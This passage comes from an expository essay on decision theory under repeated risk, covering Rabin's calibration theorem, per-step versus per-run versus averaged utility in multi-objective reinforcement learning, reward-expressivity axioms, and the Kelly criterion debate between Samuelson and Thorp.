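Megiddo also appeals to the law of large numbers. A series of n gambles pays $500n on average, with a standard deviation of $500√n (the paper mistakenly gives $250√n). The probability that the series pays more than $400n approaches 1 as n grows, so Megiddo infers that in a long enough series the agent would gamble every time. An agent with logarithmic utility does behave roughly like this. If it must commit in advance, it already prefers six gambles to six payments of $400, with an expected utility of 7.81 for the gambles and 7.78 for the payments.

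But the inference fails for u(x) = −exp(−0.001x). One gamble has an expected utility of −(1 + e⁻¹)/2, or about −0.684, which is also the utility of about $380 for certain, so the agent takes the $400. The exponential of a sum is a product, so n independent gambles have an expected utility of about −0.684ⁿ and are worth about $380n. The agent therefore refuses every gamble however many choices there are, even with a thousand choices, where the chance that gambling every time would fail to beat the certain $400,000 is less than one in a billion.

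This is mostly explained by runs where the gamble pays only about 27% of the time. As n grows, these runs become exponentially rarer, but the harm they do relative to the utility of the certain money grows exponentially at a faster rate. The law of large numbers limits only how often bad runs occur, not how much harm they do.

In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson gives an example where the switch comes very late. A donor can pay for surgery that cures one person of blindness for certain, or fund lobbying that has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. The lobbying cures slightly more people on average. If the donor's utility is the square root of the number cured, the donor prefers the lobbying only when the choice repeats more than 2,540 times. If it is ln(v + 1), where v is the number cured, the switch takes at least 5,060 repetitions, and with an exponential function it never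 happens.

Wilkinson also offers a general theorem, but it is false. The theorem is that if absolute risk aversion is strictly rising or strictly falling, a long enough series always favours the option with the higher average. The function −exp(−0.001x) − exp(−0.002x) is a counterexample. Its absolute risk aversion is strictly falling, but each of its two terms favours Megiddo's certain $400 for every n, so their sum does too. Its risk aversion approaches 0.001 as x grows, while that of the logarithm and the square root approaches zero.

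### What refusing a small bet everywhere implies

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed how quickly the utility of extra money must fall for an expected-utility maximiser to refuse a small favourable bet at every level of wealth. *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited* (Balter, Chau and Schweizer, 2022) gives a short proof. Suppose a person's utility function is concave, so each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, and the person refuses an even chance to win $11 or lose $10 at every level of wealth. Then the next $11 adds no more utility than the last $10 did. By concavity, the last $10 added at most 10/11 as much utility as the last $11. So each block of $11 adds at most 10/11 as much utility as the block before it.

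Call the value of the next $11 one unit. Everything the person could ever gain is then worth at most

1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.

Going down from current wealth, each $11 block is worth at least 10% more utility than the one above it. Losing k blocks therefore lowers utility by at least 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1ᵏ = 11 × (1.1ᵏ − 1) units. Once k reaches 8, this exceeds 11 units, the most that any prize could add. Eight blocks are $88, so this person would refuse a 50–50 bet that risks $88 for any prize, including a billion dollars.

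The same proof applies to Samuelson's bet. If the colleague refused it at every wealth, each $200 would be worth at most half of the $200 before it. He would then refuse any 50-50 bet that risked $200, however large the prize, which is harder to defend than refusing the hundred bets.

The refusals only need to cover a limited range of wealth. Andersen, Cox and colleagues quote one of Rabin's examples in *Asset Integration and Attitudes to Risk* (2017). Someone turns down an even chance to win $110 or lose $100 at every level of wealth between $100 and $300,000. With wealth of $290,000, that person would also turn down an even chance to win $12 million or lose $2,000. Balter and colleagues' tighter bounds raise the rejected prize to more than $23 million.

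Rabin took such results as evidence against expected utility as a description of how people choose, since many people refuse small favourable bets but hardly anyone is that afraid of losing $2,000. James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied in 2006 that the argument assumes a u defined over final wealth. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter 2006) summarises their reply as saying that the problem affects the expected utility of wealth but not of income. The axioms allow either version because they don't specify what an outcome is.

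The earlier function with slopes of 1 and 3.5 illustrates the reply if its kink is always at the agent's current wealth. The agent then refuses Samuelson's bet at every wealth, since the bet is always worth −75, but accepts an even chance to win $1,000 or lose $200, which is worth 500 − 350 = 150. Rabin's chain of blocks doesn't start, because a refusal at a new wealth gives the same information about u as the earlier refusal and none about larger sums.

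The drawback of this escape is that the agent values the same final wealth differently depending on how much it started with. Its valuation also depends on how it groups its bets. A hundred bets settled together are worth almost 5,000 to it, but if they are settled and judged one at a time, each is worth −75. Andersen and colleagues add that other patterns of small-stakes choice also have implausible consequences when utility is defined over income.

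To test whether people add their wealth to the prizes when choosing between lotteries, Andersen and colleagues combined the lottery choices of a sample of Danes with records of their wealth from Statistics Denmark. They used a model to estimate how much of that wealth each person appeared to count when choosing. About 77% chose as if they were counting less than 10 kroner, 83% as if counting less than 1,000 kroner, and nobody as if counting all of it. The wealth records leave out future earnings, which a careful chooser would include, but including them would probably make the neglect look larger.

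Evidence on the premise that people refuse small bets at every level of wealth is less consistent. Most experiments compare people with different wealth, who may also have different utility functions. A better test varies how much money the same person holds in the laboratory. Andersen and colleagues' subjects behaved in line with the premise in such a test, but *Small stakes risk aversion in the laboratory* reports a simple test of the same kind that clearly contradicted it.

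### How people judge a series

Samuelson's colleague was not unusual. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* lists eight studies, including one from 1999 by Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler, in which people were more likely to accept a favourable bet with possible losses if they would play it many times. Whelan thinks the most likely explanation of the colleague's answer is Benartzi and Thaler's, that he gave losses more weight than gains when he considered one bet alone.

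The fixed kink shows that accepting a series after refusing one bet is not by itself a mistake. One play and a hundred plays are different lotteries, so Moher and Koehler, in *Bracketing effects on risk tolerance*, separate this comparison from experiments in which people face the same sequence of decisions either one at a time or in larger groups. If people choose differently only because of the grouping, their choices conflict with expected utility more directly, because the available lotteries have not changed.

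Redelmeier and Tversky (1992), in *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects*, found that some people rejected a single gamble but accepted a repeated one, so they must have considered the combined results. But when the experimenters singled out one gamble from a larger set, people tended to judge it as if it stood alone. Physicians similarly made different choices when they considered problems case by case than when they considered them more broadly.

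### Small risks over a lifetime

Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, challenges theories that try to make the colleague's answers rational by giving up expected utility, by asking how long the series should be if people should judge a bet as part of one. The main target is Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. That theory starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², it is the expected utility of the worse of two independent tries.

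Suppose the colleague's utility is money and r(p) = p². One bet scores −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, two bets score −12.50 and three score about +9.40. A hundred bets score about $4,155 (Thoma gives $4,004.56, which is slightly too low). He therefore refuses one or two bets but accepts a hundred, even though his utility function has no kink.

Thoma then supposes that the agent is offered one bet on each of a hundred days and learns the total only at the end. He can choose in two standard ways. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, so he accepts every bet. A sophisticated agent treats each day as a new problem and predicts what he will do later. He would refuse the bet on the last day, so on the day before he also faces what amounts to a single bet and refuses it. Repeating this reasoning for each earlier day, known as backward induction, leads him to refuse all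 hundred. He would even pay up to the full value of the series to force himself to accept. An expected-utility maximiser never faces this conflict, but with risk-weighted scores, as with medians, backward induction may miss the best plan.

Many defenders of alternatives to expected utility favour resolute choice for this reason. Thoma objects that people face small risks all their lives, such as an unreliable train or a restaurant that is sometimes awful. Thoma shares the common view among decision theorists that a choice made in a small world is rational only if the agent has good reason to think they would make the same choice in the grand world. A resolute agent who considers a lifetime of small risks together will accept nearly every favourable one, just as if r(p) were p. The theory was meant to justify the colleague's refusal of one bet, but that refusal now looks like a failure to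 consider the rest of his life.

A defender could let people choose how far ahead to plan, or let them be resolute only sometimes. Thoma replies that the same r would then permit taking all of the bets, some of them or none, so it would offer little guidance and would no longer describe a steady trait such as prudence. Thoma thinks any theory that endorses the colleague's pattern has the same problem, because it scores a bet differently alone than in a series.

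Wilkinson defends risk aversion by pointing out that Thoma's convergence happens only in the limit, while a life contains finitely many choices. In the blindness example, an agent with r(p) = p² eventually prefers the lobbying, but only after roughly 320,000 repetitions, not the 11 that Wilkinson calculates. Eleven rounds of lobbying score about 1.1, against 11 for the surgery. The larger number makes Wilkinson's case much stronger. Other risky choices in the same life can bring the switch forward, but how much depends on the size of those risks relative to the choice at hand.

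Some choices also have stakes so large that the other choices in a person's life can't average out the risk. Wilkinson mentions a political leader deciding whether to start a war and an elderly philanthropist writing a will. Wilkinson argues that when two theories agree about everyday choices such as lunch but disagree about the war, it still matters a great deal which one is right. Thoma's conclusion is about small stakes, where the argument is strong as long as the person can follow a plan made at the start.

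## Applying utility to a step, a run or an average over runs

The last section described an agent that rejects a hundred of Samuelson's bets if it applies its utility function to each bet, but accepts them if it applies the function to their total. It could also apply the function to the average total over many repetitions of the series. Computer scientists have studied these three uses of a utility function in a standard model of repeated choice.

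### Three places for the same function

A Markov decision process models an agent that acts step by step. At each step the process is in some state s, and the agent chooses an action a. The process then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward R. A run is one complete sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards,

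G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ is below 1 if later rewards count for less. Runs of a fixed length often use γ = 1. A memoryless policy chooses each action from the current state alone, possibly at random. A history-dependent policy can also use what happened earlier in the run.

The usual policy value is the expected return, E[G]. But many agents have several goals, so each reward is a list of numbers. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe a reservoir whose operator wants to generate electricity, supply irrigation water and prevent floods. The operator needs a function u that turns such a list into one number, and must decide when to apply it:

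- To each step: E[Σ γᵗ u(Rₜ)].
- To each run: E[u(Σ γᵗ Rₜ)], which researchers call expected scalarised returns, or ESR.
- To the average over runs: u(E[Σ γᵗ Rₜ]), or scalarised expected returns, SER.

If u is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the goals, all three formulas reduce to u(E[G]). Applying a weighted sum to a total gives the same number as applying it to each part and adding the results, and the same is true of averages.

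If u is not linear, the right formula depends on what the agent cares about. Hayes and colleagues recommend ESR for a patient, who will go through a treatment once and must live with the result. A commuter might use SER to balance cost and comfort over a year of journeys, or ESR to balance them on every trip. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) use car collisions to support the per-step formula in *It's a matter of timescale*. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, so many light bumps are less dangerous than one violent crash.

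### A truck and two villages

Suppose a charity has a truck for two days a week to supply a northern and a southern village. Its u is the number of tonnes that the worse-supplied village receives, so u(x, y) = min(x, y). It is considering three policies:

- Toss a coin and spend both days on the village it selects, delivering 5 tonnes a day. The week's total is (10, 0) or (0, 10).
- Deliver to a depot between the villages, where each collects 2 tonnes a day. The total is always (4, 4).
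- Serve the north on the first day and the south on the second, losing some time to the change of route. The total is always (4.5, 4.5).

| Policy | u applied to each day | u applied to each week (ESR) | u applied to the average week (SER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Depot | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One day each | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Each formula selects a different policy. The coin toss scores 5 when utility is applied to its average delivery, which is (5, 5), although one of the two villages gets nothing each week.

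The first two formulas are both expected values of a function of the complete run, so they obey the independence axiom, but SER doesn't. Under SER, always going north has an average of (10, 0) and scores 0, so the charity should prefer the depot, which scores 4. The preference reverses when each option is mixed with an even chance of always going south. The first mixture is the coin toss, which scores 5, while the second has an average of (2, 7) and scores 2.

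No outcome utility for single weeks can reproduce this ranking. It would have to be higher for (4, 4) than for both (10, 0) and (0, 10), because the depot beats going north and going south. But then (4, 4) would also beat the coin toss, which is an even chance of the two, contrary to the ranking. The SER value of a policy is therefore not the expected value of any function of a run. Under SER, choosing a policy by coin toss raises the score from 0 to 5, whereas an expected-utility maximiser gains nothing by it. Hayes and colleagues note that people may object to a random policy even when it scores best, as a patient would if a doctor chose between medicines at random.

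SER makes more sense if the outcome is a long series of weeks. Suppose the charity cares about the average delivery over K weeks and tosses the coin afresh each week. The expected value of u is 0 for one week and 2.5 for two. It first exceeds the depot's 4 at 16 weeks, reaches 4.6 at 100 weeks and approaches 5 as K grows. This is ordinary expected utility with the whole series as the outcome, and SER is its limit. That limit doesn't justify using SER for a charity that will visit only once. A charity that will visit many times doesn't need a coin, because it can go north one week and south the next and average (5, 5) after two weeks.

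### Utility as a function of visit frequencies

A broader version of SER scores a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. For a discounted process this frequency, the policy's "occupancy", is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies sum to 1. An undiscounted version uses the long-run share of steps instead. A general-utility Markov decision process ranks policies by f(d), where f can be any function of these frequencies. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "general utility function" for f. If f is linear, it multiplies each frequency by a fixed reward and sums the products, which gives the ordinary expected return up to a constant factor.

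Non-linear functions can express goals that fixed rewards describe badly. A robot exploring a building may need to spread its time evenly over the rooms, so the value of entering a room depends on how often the robot goes there. An apprentice may need to match an expert's visit frequencies. Here "utility" is a score for a policy's behaviour as a whole, not for any single visit.

The frequencies in d are averages over all the runs a policy could produce. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) examines evaluating the policy on K runs instead. The score is then the expected value of f applied to the frequencies observed in those K runs. With K = 1 this is like ESR, and as K grows it approaches f(d), which is like SER.

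In their simplest counterexample, an agent leaves a starting point for one of two places and stays there forever. Let f be the sum of the squared long-run frequencies, where lower scores are better and an even split of time scores lowest. A policy that picks the place by coin toss has average frequencies of ½ and ½, which score ½, but each run spends all its time in one place and scores 1. When frequencies are averaged over K runs, the expected score is ½ + 1/(2K), so its gap from ½ halves when the number of runs doubles. Santos and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap that shrinks at the same rate for a class of strongly curved functions f.

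If f is linear, the two scores always agree. If f is non-linear and the process is discounted, they can differ even when each run is infinitely long, because the early steps carry most of the weight and the randomness in them never averages out. With long-run average frequencies, the scores agree if f is continuous and bounded and every policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. One endless run then visits each state in the same proportions as the average over all runs. The scores can still differ if a run may get stuck in one of several separate sets, as in the counterexample.

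Santos and colleagues checked this in simulations of three small processes. When they added a little noise, so that the agent could always move from any state to any other, the gap disappeared in all three for long-run averages but remained with discounting. Earlier work had suggested that the gap would fade in infinitely long runs generally.

### Why a single run calls for memory

In the truck example, suppose a flood on the first day cuts off one of the two villages, each with equal probability, so the truck delivers 5 tonnes to the other. On the second day both roads are open and the driver chooses. A driver who remembers the first day goes to the village that was cut off, so every week ends at (5, 5) and scores 5. A driver who can't remember gets the highest SER by tossing a coin. Half the weeks then end at (5, 5) and the other half at (10, 0) or (0, 10). The average is still (5, 5),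 so SER is still 5, but ESR is 2.5.

Both drivers visit each village equally often on the second day, so a score that depends only on average frequencies is the same for both. In any discounted process, every history-dependent policy has the same average frequencies as some memoryless policy, which may be random. Memory therefore never improves f(d), but it can improve the score of a single run. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) prove in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* that, on a single run, the best history-dependent policy can beat every policy that uses only the current state and the time. A policy that uses both can in turn beat every policy that uses only the state.

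They also show how to recover an ordinary decision process by adding a running record of the visits so far to the state, giving no score until the end, and then applying f to the record. For an infinite discounted run, the method cuts the run off at a late step, which introduces an error that shrinks as the cutoff gets later. Backward induction works again because the enlarged state contains everything required to compute f. Megiddo's agent needed the same kind of record, because it had to know its earlier winnings before choosing between $400 and a gamble.

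The drawback is that the number of states grows very rapidly with the length of the run. Santos and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Their proof turns a well-known puzzle into a decision process. An agent goes through a row of numbers, including or skipping each, and tries to make the included ones add up to a target. If f is the squared distance from the target, a perfect score is possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

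In practice, approximate planning still helped. Santos and colleagues compared a tree search, which simulates possible continuations before each action, with the policy that is best for infinitely many runs. They tested nine combinations of task and environment, with ten runs for each. The search scored better on single runs in eight combinations and tied in the ninth. In one grid-world task, where the agent had to imitate another policy, the search reduced the error from 0.05 to 0.02.

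### Three workers and a toxic workplace

Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem may need all three formulas. In their example, an employer assigns three workers to three tasks every day for 30 days. Each worker's daily dose of a toxic substance is (1 − skill) × the toxicity of the task, plus some random noise, and never falls below zero. Without the noise, the daily doses are:

| | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
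|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Worker 2 (skill 0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 (skill 0.20) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The employer's utility is the sum of three S-shaped functions, one for each worker's dose. For a single day, each function is almost 1 when the dose is well below 25, ½ at 25 and almost 0 well above it. The monthly function has the same shape but equals ½ at 400. Mertens and colleagues used the daily function for the per-step criterion and the monthly one for both ESR and SER.

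Under the per-step criterion, the workers mostly stayed on the tasks that matched their skill. Under ESR they rotated, which kept everyone's monthly dose near 400 but sometimes put workers over the daily limit. The SER schedule rotated workers 1 and 2 to keep their monthly doses under 400 and "sacrificed" worker 3, whose dose went far above that. A fourth schedule, trained on the product of all three scores, put worker 3 on the most toxic task even more often.

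Mertens and colleagues call the experiment an illustrative proof of concept. They trained each criterion with only three random seeds and used a different learning algorithm for each, so the differences may come partly from the algorithms. Their utility function suggests that this happened with ESR and SER. A rotating schedule that keeps all three workers near 400 earns about ½ for each, or 1.5 in total. Leaving worker 3 on task 1 every day, with worker 1 on task 2 and worker 2 on task 3, earns at least 1.9. These figures hold under both criteria because most of the daily noise averages out over a month. The rotating schedule is therefore not the best one for ESR, and the algorithm probably failed to find a better one. With an S-shaped utility, concentrating the harm on one person gives a higher total under either criterion, since extra exposure barely lowers a worker's utility once that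 worker is far above the threshold.

The contrast between daily and monthly utility is better supported. If the workers stay on the tasks that match their skill, every average daily dose is below 25, but worker 1 receives about 525 in a month. Mertens and colleagues describe the workers as safe under this criterion, but that holds only for the daily limit.

They also conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection, and arithmetic supports this. Dividing each worker's dose by (1 − skill) gives the toxicity of that worker's task, and the three toxicities always total 105 a day. If all three workers received the same average dose x, then 4x + 2.5x + 1.25x = 105, which makes x about 13.5 a day, or 406 a month. Any schedule with unequal averages gives at least one worker more, so no schedule can keep all three below 400 a month on average.

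### When per-step rewards are enough

Ordinary Markov decision processes assign a number to each step and add these numbers to score a run. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, worked out which preferences such sums can represent. They start with preferences between lotteries whose outcomes are complete runs. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every run has a utility, but the axioms don't require the utilities of different runs to be related.

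Their first additional axiom is memorylessness: when two lotteries over futures start from the same state, the preference between them doesn't depend on how the agent got there. With this axiom, each step t needs only two numbers, a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t), and the utility of a step followed by a future τ is

u(t, then τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ).

The exponential function from the last section, u(x) = 1 − e^(−ax), has this form, where x is total winnings. After a payment of x, a further payment of y brings the total utility to (1 − e^(−ax)) + e^(−ax) u(y), so the reward is 1 − e^(−ax) and the multiplier is e^(−ax). An agent with this utility can ignore its past winnings, but one with logarithmic utility has to track them, because its choice between the $400 and the gamble changes once it has won enough.

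A plain sum of rewards requires a multiplier of 1, which takes a stronger axiom, additivity. Roughly, additivity requires that replacing the past that two options share never changes how the agent ranks them, even when that past is only one branch of a larger lottery. This implies that for a step t and a future τ that could follow it, the agent must be indifferent between an even chance of both or neither and an even chance of one or the other. If t and τ each pay $400, the first lottery is a coin flip between $800 and nothing, and the second is $400 for certain. Anyone who prefers the certain $400 violates additivity, so a sum of rewards implies indifference to risk in the total reward.

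Enlarging the state removes this restriction. If the state includes total winnings, or the tonnes delivered to each village so far, the reward for a step can be the change in u that the step produces. These changes add up to the final u, so ESR with any u becomes an ordinary sum of rewards. The reward has to include negative changes. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a marathon runner who rewards every improvement on the previous day's time. Without an equal penalty for getting slower, the best plan is to slow down and improve repeatedly.

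No such enlargement works for SER, because SER violates independence, and every expected sum of rewards satisfies that axiom. Thresholds on probability have the same problem. Suppose an ambulance service wants at least a 90% probability of arriving in time and sees no benefit in going higher. Under any utility for single runs, the score changes at a constant rate as that probability rises, so if 90% is better than 80%, then 95% must be better than 90%.

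Some rankings obey independence and still need a larger state. Suppose a driver may keep left on both days of a trip or keep right on both, but must not switch. If each day is rewarded separately, left–left and right–right together earn as much as left–right and right–left together. So the two acceptable policies can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones unless the second day's reward depends on the first day's choice. Abel and Ho recount a general result, which they and five colleagues published in 2021, that rewards based on the current state alone cannot separate some sets of acceptable policies from the rest. Such rewards can, however, make any single deterministic memoryless policy the best, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, by giving +1 for following it and −1 for departing from it.

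*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. ESR with an arbitrary u can produce exactly the rankings that come from assigning a number to each run and averaging. With enough reward functions, SER can produce every ranking that comes from a function of visit frequencies, which includes all the ESR rankings and others. But this comparison covers only memoryless policies. The two truck drivers have the same visit frequencies but different ESR scores, so once policies can use memory, no function of visit frequencies matches the ESR ranking.

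Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) later proved, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, that rewards based on the current step can represent an agent's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and one axiom about delay. Their version lets the discount factor differ from step to step, so it plays the same role as the multiplier m(t). *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that an agent with goals it cannot compare has no such reward function, since completeness is one of the four axioms.

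*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for lexicographic goals, where the agent considers a second goal only to break ties in the first. An agent has such goals if, for example, it would not accept any risk of death, however small, for any amount of money. Lexicographic goals violate continuity, and Abel and Ho list them among the objectives that ordinary rewards cannot express, along with limits on average cost and targets that only have to be good enough.

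## Betting for the highest long-run growth

A gambler who scores each bet by the change in the logarithm of their wealth is using a per-step reward that adds up over a run. Someone with logarithmic outcome utility would maximise the expected total of these rewards. But John Kelly, the Bell Labs engineer who proposed this way of betting in 1956, justified the logarithm without relying on anyone's utility, and economists have argued about his justification ever since.

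### The Kelly rule

Suppose a fair coin returns three times the stake on heads and nothing on tails, and a gambler can bet on it again and again. If the gambler always stakes a share f of their current wealth, heads multiplies that wealth by 1 + 2f and tails multiplies it by 1 − f. After n tosses with h heads,

Wₙ = W₀ × (1 + 2f)ʰ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʰ.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by n gives the average growth per toss:

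(1/n) ln(Wₙ/W₀) = (h/n) ln(1 + 2f) + (1 − h/n) ln(1 − f).

By the law of large numbers, h/n approaches ½, so the average growth approaches

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 2f) + ½ ln(1 − f).

The slope of g is 1/(1 + 2f) − 1/(2(1 − f)), which is zero when 2(1 − f) = 1 + 2f, so the best share is f = ¼. Wealth then rises by half or falls by a quarter on each toss, and g is ½ ln 1.125, which corresponds to about 6.1% growth per toss. With a share of one half, wealth doubles or halves and the growth rate is zero. Any larger share makes the growth rate negative, although each bet is favourable. For bets that either win or lose the whole stake, Ziemba and MacLean's *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* gives the best share as the edge divided by the odds. Here the edge (the average profit per dollar bet) is 0.50 and the odds are 2 to 1, which again gives ¼.

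Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, asked how much an unreliable wire was worth to a gambler who received tips over it. He knew that von Neumann's utility theory could measure how bad each error was, but he thought that approach too general to reveal anything about communication. He instead measured the wire's worth by how fast it let the gambler's money grow. He wrote that the logarithm appears because it is "additive in repeated bets" and the law of large numbers applies to it, not because of how the gambler values money.

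Kelly supported this with a variation in which the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His winnings now add up instead of multiplying, so Kelly advised him to maximise expected money on each bet. With the tripling coin, he should stake the whole dollar every week. The gambler now maximises money instead of log wealth, even though his values haven't changed.

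### Growing faster, getting ahead and being better off

People make three claims for the Kelly rule:

- It gives the highest growth rate.
- It ends up ahead of any other rule with a probability that approaches one.
- It gives the highest expected utility if the series is long enough.

The derivation above proves the claim about growth only against rivals who also stake a fixed share, a limitation Kelly himself pointed out. In 1961, the probabilist Leo Breiman proved it against rivals who vary their stakes. *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (Algoet and Cover, 1988) extended the result to markets with any pattern of returns.

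The claim about getting ahead follows from the claim about growth. Against a rival who stakes half their wealth on each toss, the Kelly bettor is ahead whenever fewer than 58.5% of the tosses have landed heads. The probability of this is 62% after 10 tosses and 96% after 100. After 1,000 tosses, the rival leads in fewer than one run in 20 million. Breiman's version requires the rival to be "essentially different", meaning that the gap in expected log wealth must grow without limit. A rival who departs from the rule for a few bets and then follows it may stay ahead forever.

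The claim about expected utility does not follow from either of the others. The probability of being ahead depends only on the share of runs in which a policy is ahead, while expected utility also depends on how much is at stake in each run. A gambler who stakes everything on every toss is broke after 100 tosses unless all of them land heads. But the average wealth from this policy is 1.5¹⁰⁰ times the starting amount, against 1.125¹⁰⁰ for the Kelly rule, so an agent with linear utility prefers it. More rounds don't change this, because such an agent can treat each bet as the last. In *When and why should you use the Kelly criterion?*, Baker describes expecting the early bets to be more cautious, then abandoning that view after working backwards from the final bet.

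Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke and being rich, so he did not make the mistaken claim.

### Tom, Dick and Harriet

Others did make it, or came close. Henry Latané proposed the same rule to investors in 1959, independently of Kelly, and Samuelson took one of Latané's footnotes to mean that the rule approximately maximises expected utility. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971, reprinted 2011), Samuelson accepted that the rule is "virtually certain" to produce more wealth in a long series, but denied that this makes it the best rule, or nearly the best, for any finite number of bets.

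His counterexample was the family of power utilities, u(w) = w^γ/γ. With the tripling coin, the stake that maximises expected utility satisfies

(1 + 2f)/(1 − f) = 2^(1/(1 − γ)).

The logarithm corresponds to γ = 0, which gives ¼. Mossin showed that these functions are myopic, so each investor stakes the same share of wealth at every toss, however many tosses remain.

Samuelson later gave some of these investors names in letters to the finance professor William Ziemba. Tom's utility is √w, Dick's is log w and Harriet's is −1/w. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, added Victor, whose utility is linear. If each of them starts with $1 and bets on the tripling coin 100 times, the results are:

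| Investor | Best stake | Median final wealth | Average final wealth | Chance that Dick is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harriet (−1/w) | 12.1% | $81 | $361 | 82% |
| Dick (log w) | 25% | $361 | $130,000 | |
| Tom (√w) | 50% | $1 | $4.9 billion | 96% |
| Victor (w) | 100% | $0 | $4 × 10¹⁷ | Almost 100% |

Suppose Dick persuades Harriet to use his stake. Each toss then multiplies 1/w by ⅔ or 4/3, which average exactly 1, so her expected utility doesn't change. After 1,000 tosses her median wealth would be more than 10²⁵ times her starting wealth, yet by her own preferences playing is no better than not playing. Her own stake is as good to her as a certain gain of 2.9% per toss, which turns $1 into about $18 after 100 tosses.

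Harriet's loss comes mainly from runs in which about a third of the tosses land heads. After 33 heads in 100 tosses, Dick's rule leaves less than a third of a cent of each dollar, so 1/w is about 360. Runs this bad have a probability below one in a thousand, but the harm grows as fast as the probability shrinks, as with the exponential utility in Megiddo's gamble.

Tom would also lose by switching to Dick's stake, but for the opposite reason, because he would give up too much in the lucky runs. To him, 100 tosses at his own stake are as good as $130,000 for certain, while 100 tosses at Dick's are as good as only $7,200, even though Dick is ahead of him in 96% of runs. Tom's growth rate is zero, so his wealth keeps rising above every level and falling below every positive level, but it never reaches zero. Ziemba's claim that Tom will eventually go bankrupt is therefore wrong for this coin.

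The claim can also fail when utility has a ceiling, as Harriet's does. If utility also has a floor at zero wealth, like that of the traveller who only needs the bus fare, many rules are almost equally good over a long series of bets. With any fixed stake between zero and one half, the probability of reaching the fare approaches one as the series gets longer. Samuelson found that the exact optimum in such cases varies the stake, and is usually riskier than the Kelly rule when the investor is poor and safer when the investor is rich.

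Samuelson returned to the subject in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), which he wrote almost entirely in words of one syllable. He again granted that the log maximiser would beat him with a probability that approaches one. But he added that the log maximiser's growth can fall so far short of his own as to "force me to shun your mode of play" (quoted in RiversHedge's *some random thoughts on growth optimal*, 2021).

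A simulation by Ziemba and Donald Hausch illustrates the risk. They started with $1,000 and placed 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14%, and repeated this 1,000 times. The Kelly rule produced more than $100,000 in 166 runs, while staking half as much did so once. But the Kelly bettor finished without a profit in 130 runs, compared with 46 when staking half as much, and had $18 left in the worst run.

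In *Fallacy of the Log-Normal Approximation to Optimal Portfolio Decision Making*, Merton and Samuelson (1974) criticized a related shortcut, which computes expected utility from only the mean and variance of log wealth because its distribution is roughly bell-shaped after many bets. If Harriet uses Dick's stake, the exact average of 1/w stays at 1, but the approximation gives 3.2 after 1,000 tosses, and the error keeps growing. The bell curve fits typical runs well but extreme runs badly, and Harriet's expected utility depends on the extreme ones.

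### Choosing growth as the goal

The mathematician Edward Thorp, who used the Kelly rule at blackjack and later to manage investments, agreed with Samuelson about expected utility and had already published the example of linear utility himself. *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* (Thorp, 1971) presents the rule as a method for people with certain goals. One such goal is to be almost certain of ending up with more wealth than an essentially different strategy would have produced. Thorp thought this goal suited most institutional portfolio managers, and wealthy families who spend little of what they own.

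Another goal is to reach a large target wealth quickly. Breiman proved that the Kelly rule has the shortest expected time to reach a target in the limit as the target grows. With the tripling coin, multiplying wealth by 1,000 takes roughly 117 tosses at Dick's stake and 157 at Harriet's.

Samuelson had objected that choosing whichever option will probably come out ahead can lead to circular preferences, as in his example with 51% chances. Thorp replied that this can't happen when the chosen option is certain to come out ahead. If the probabilities are merely high, transitivity nearly holds: when X beats Y with probability 1 − a and Y beats Z with probability 1 − b, X beats Z with probability at least 1 − a − b. This answers the objection for long series, but it gives Harriet no reason to adopt the goal.

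### Markowitz's long run

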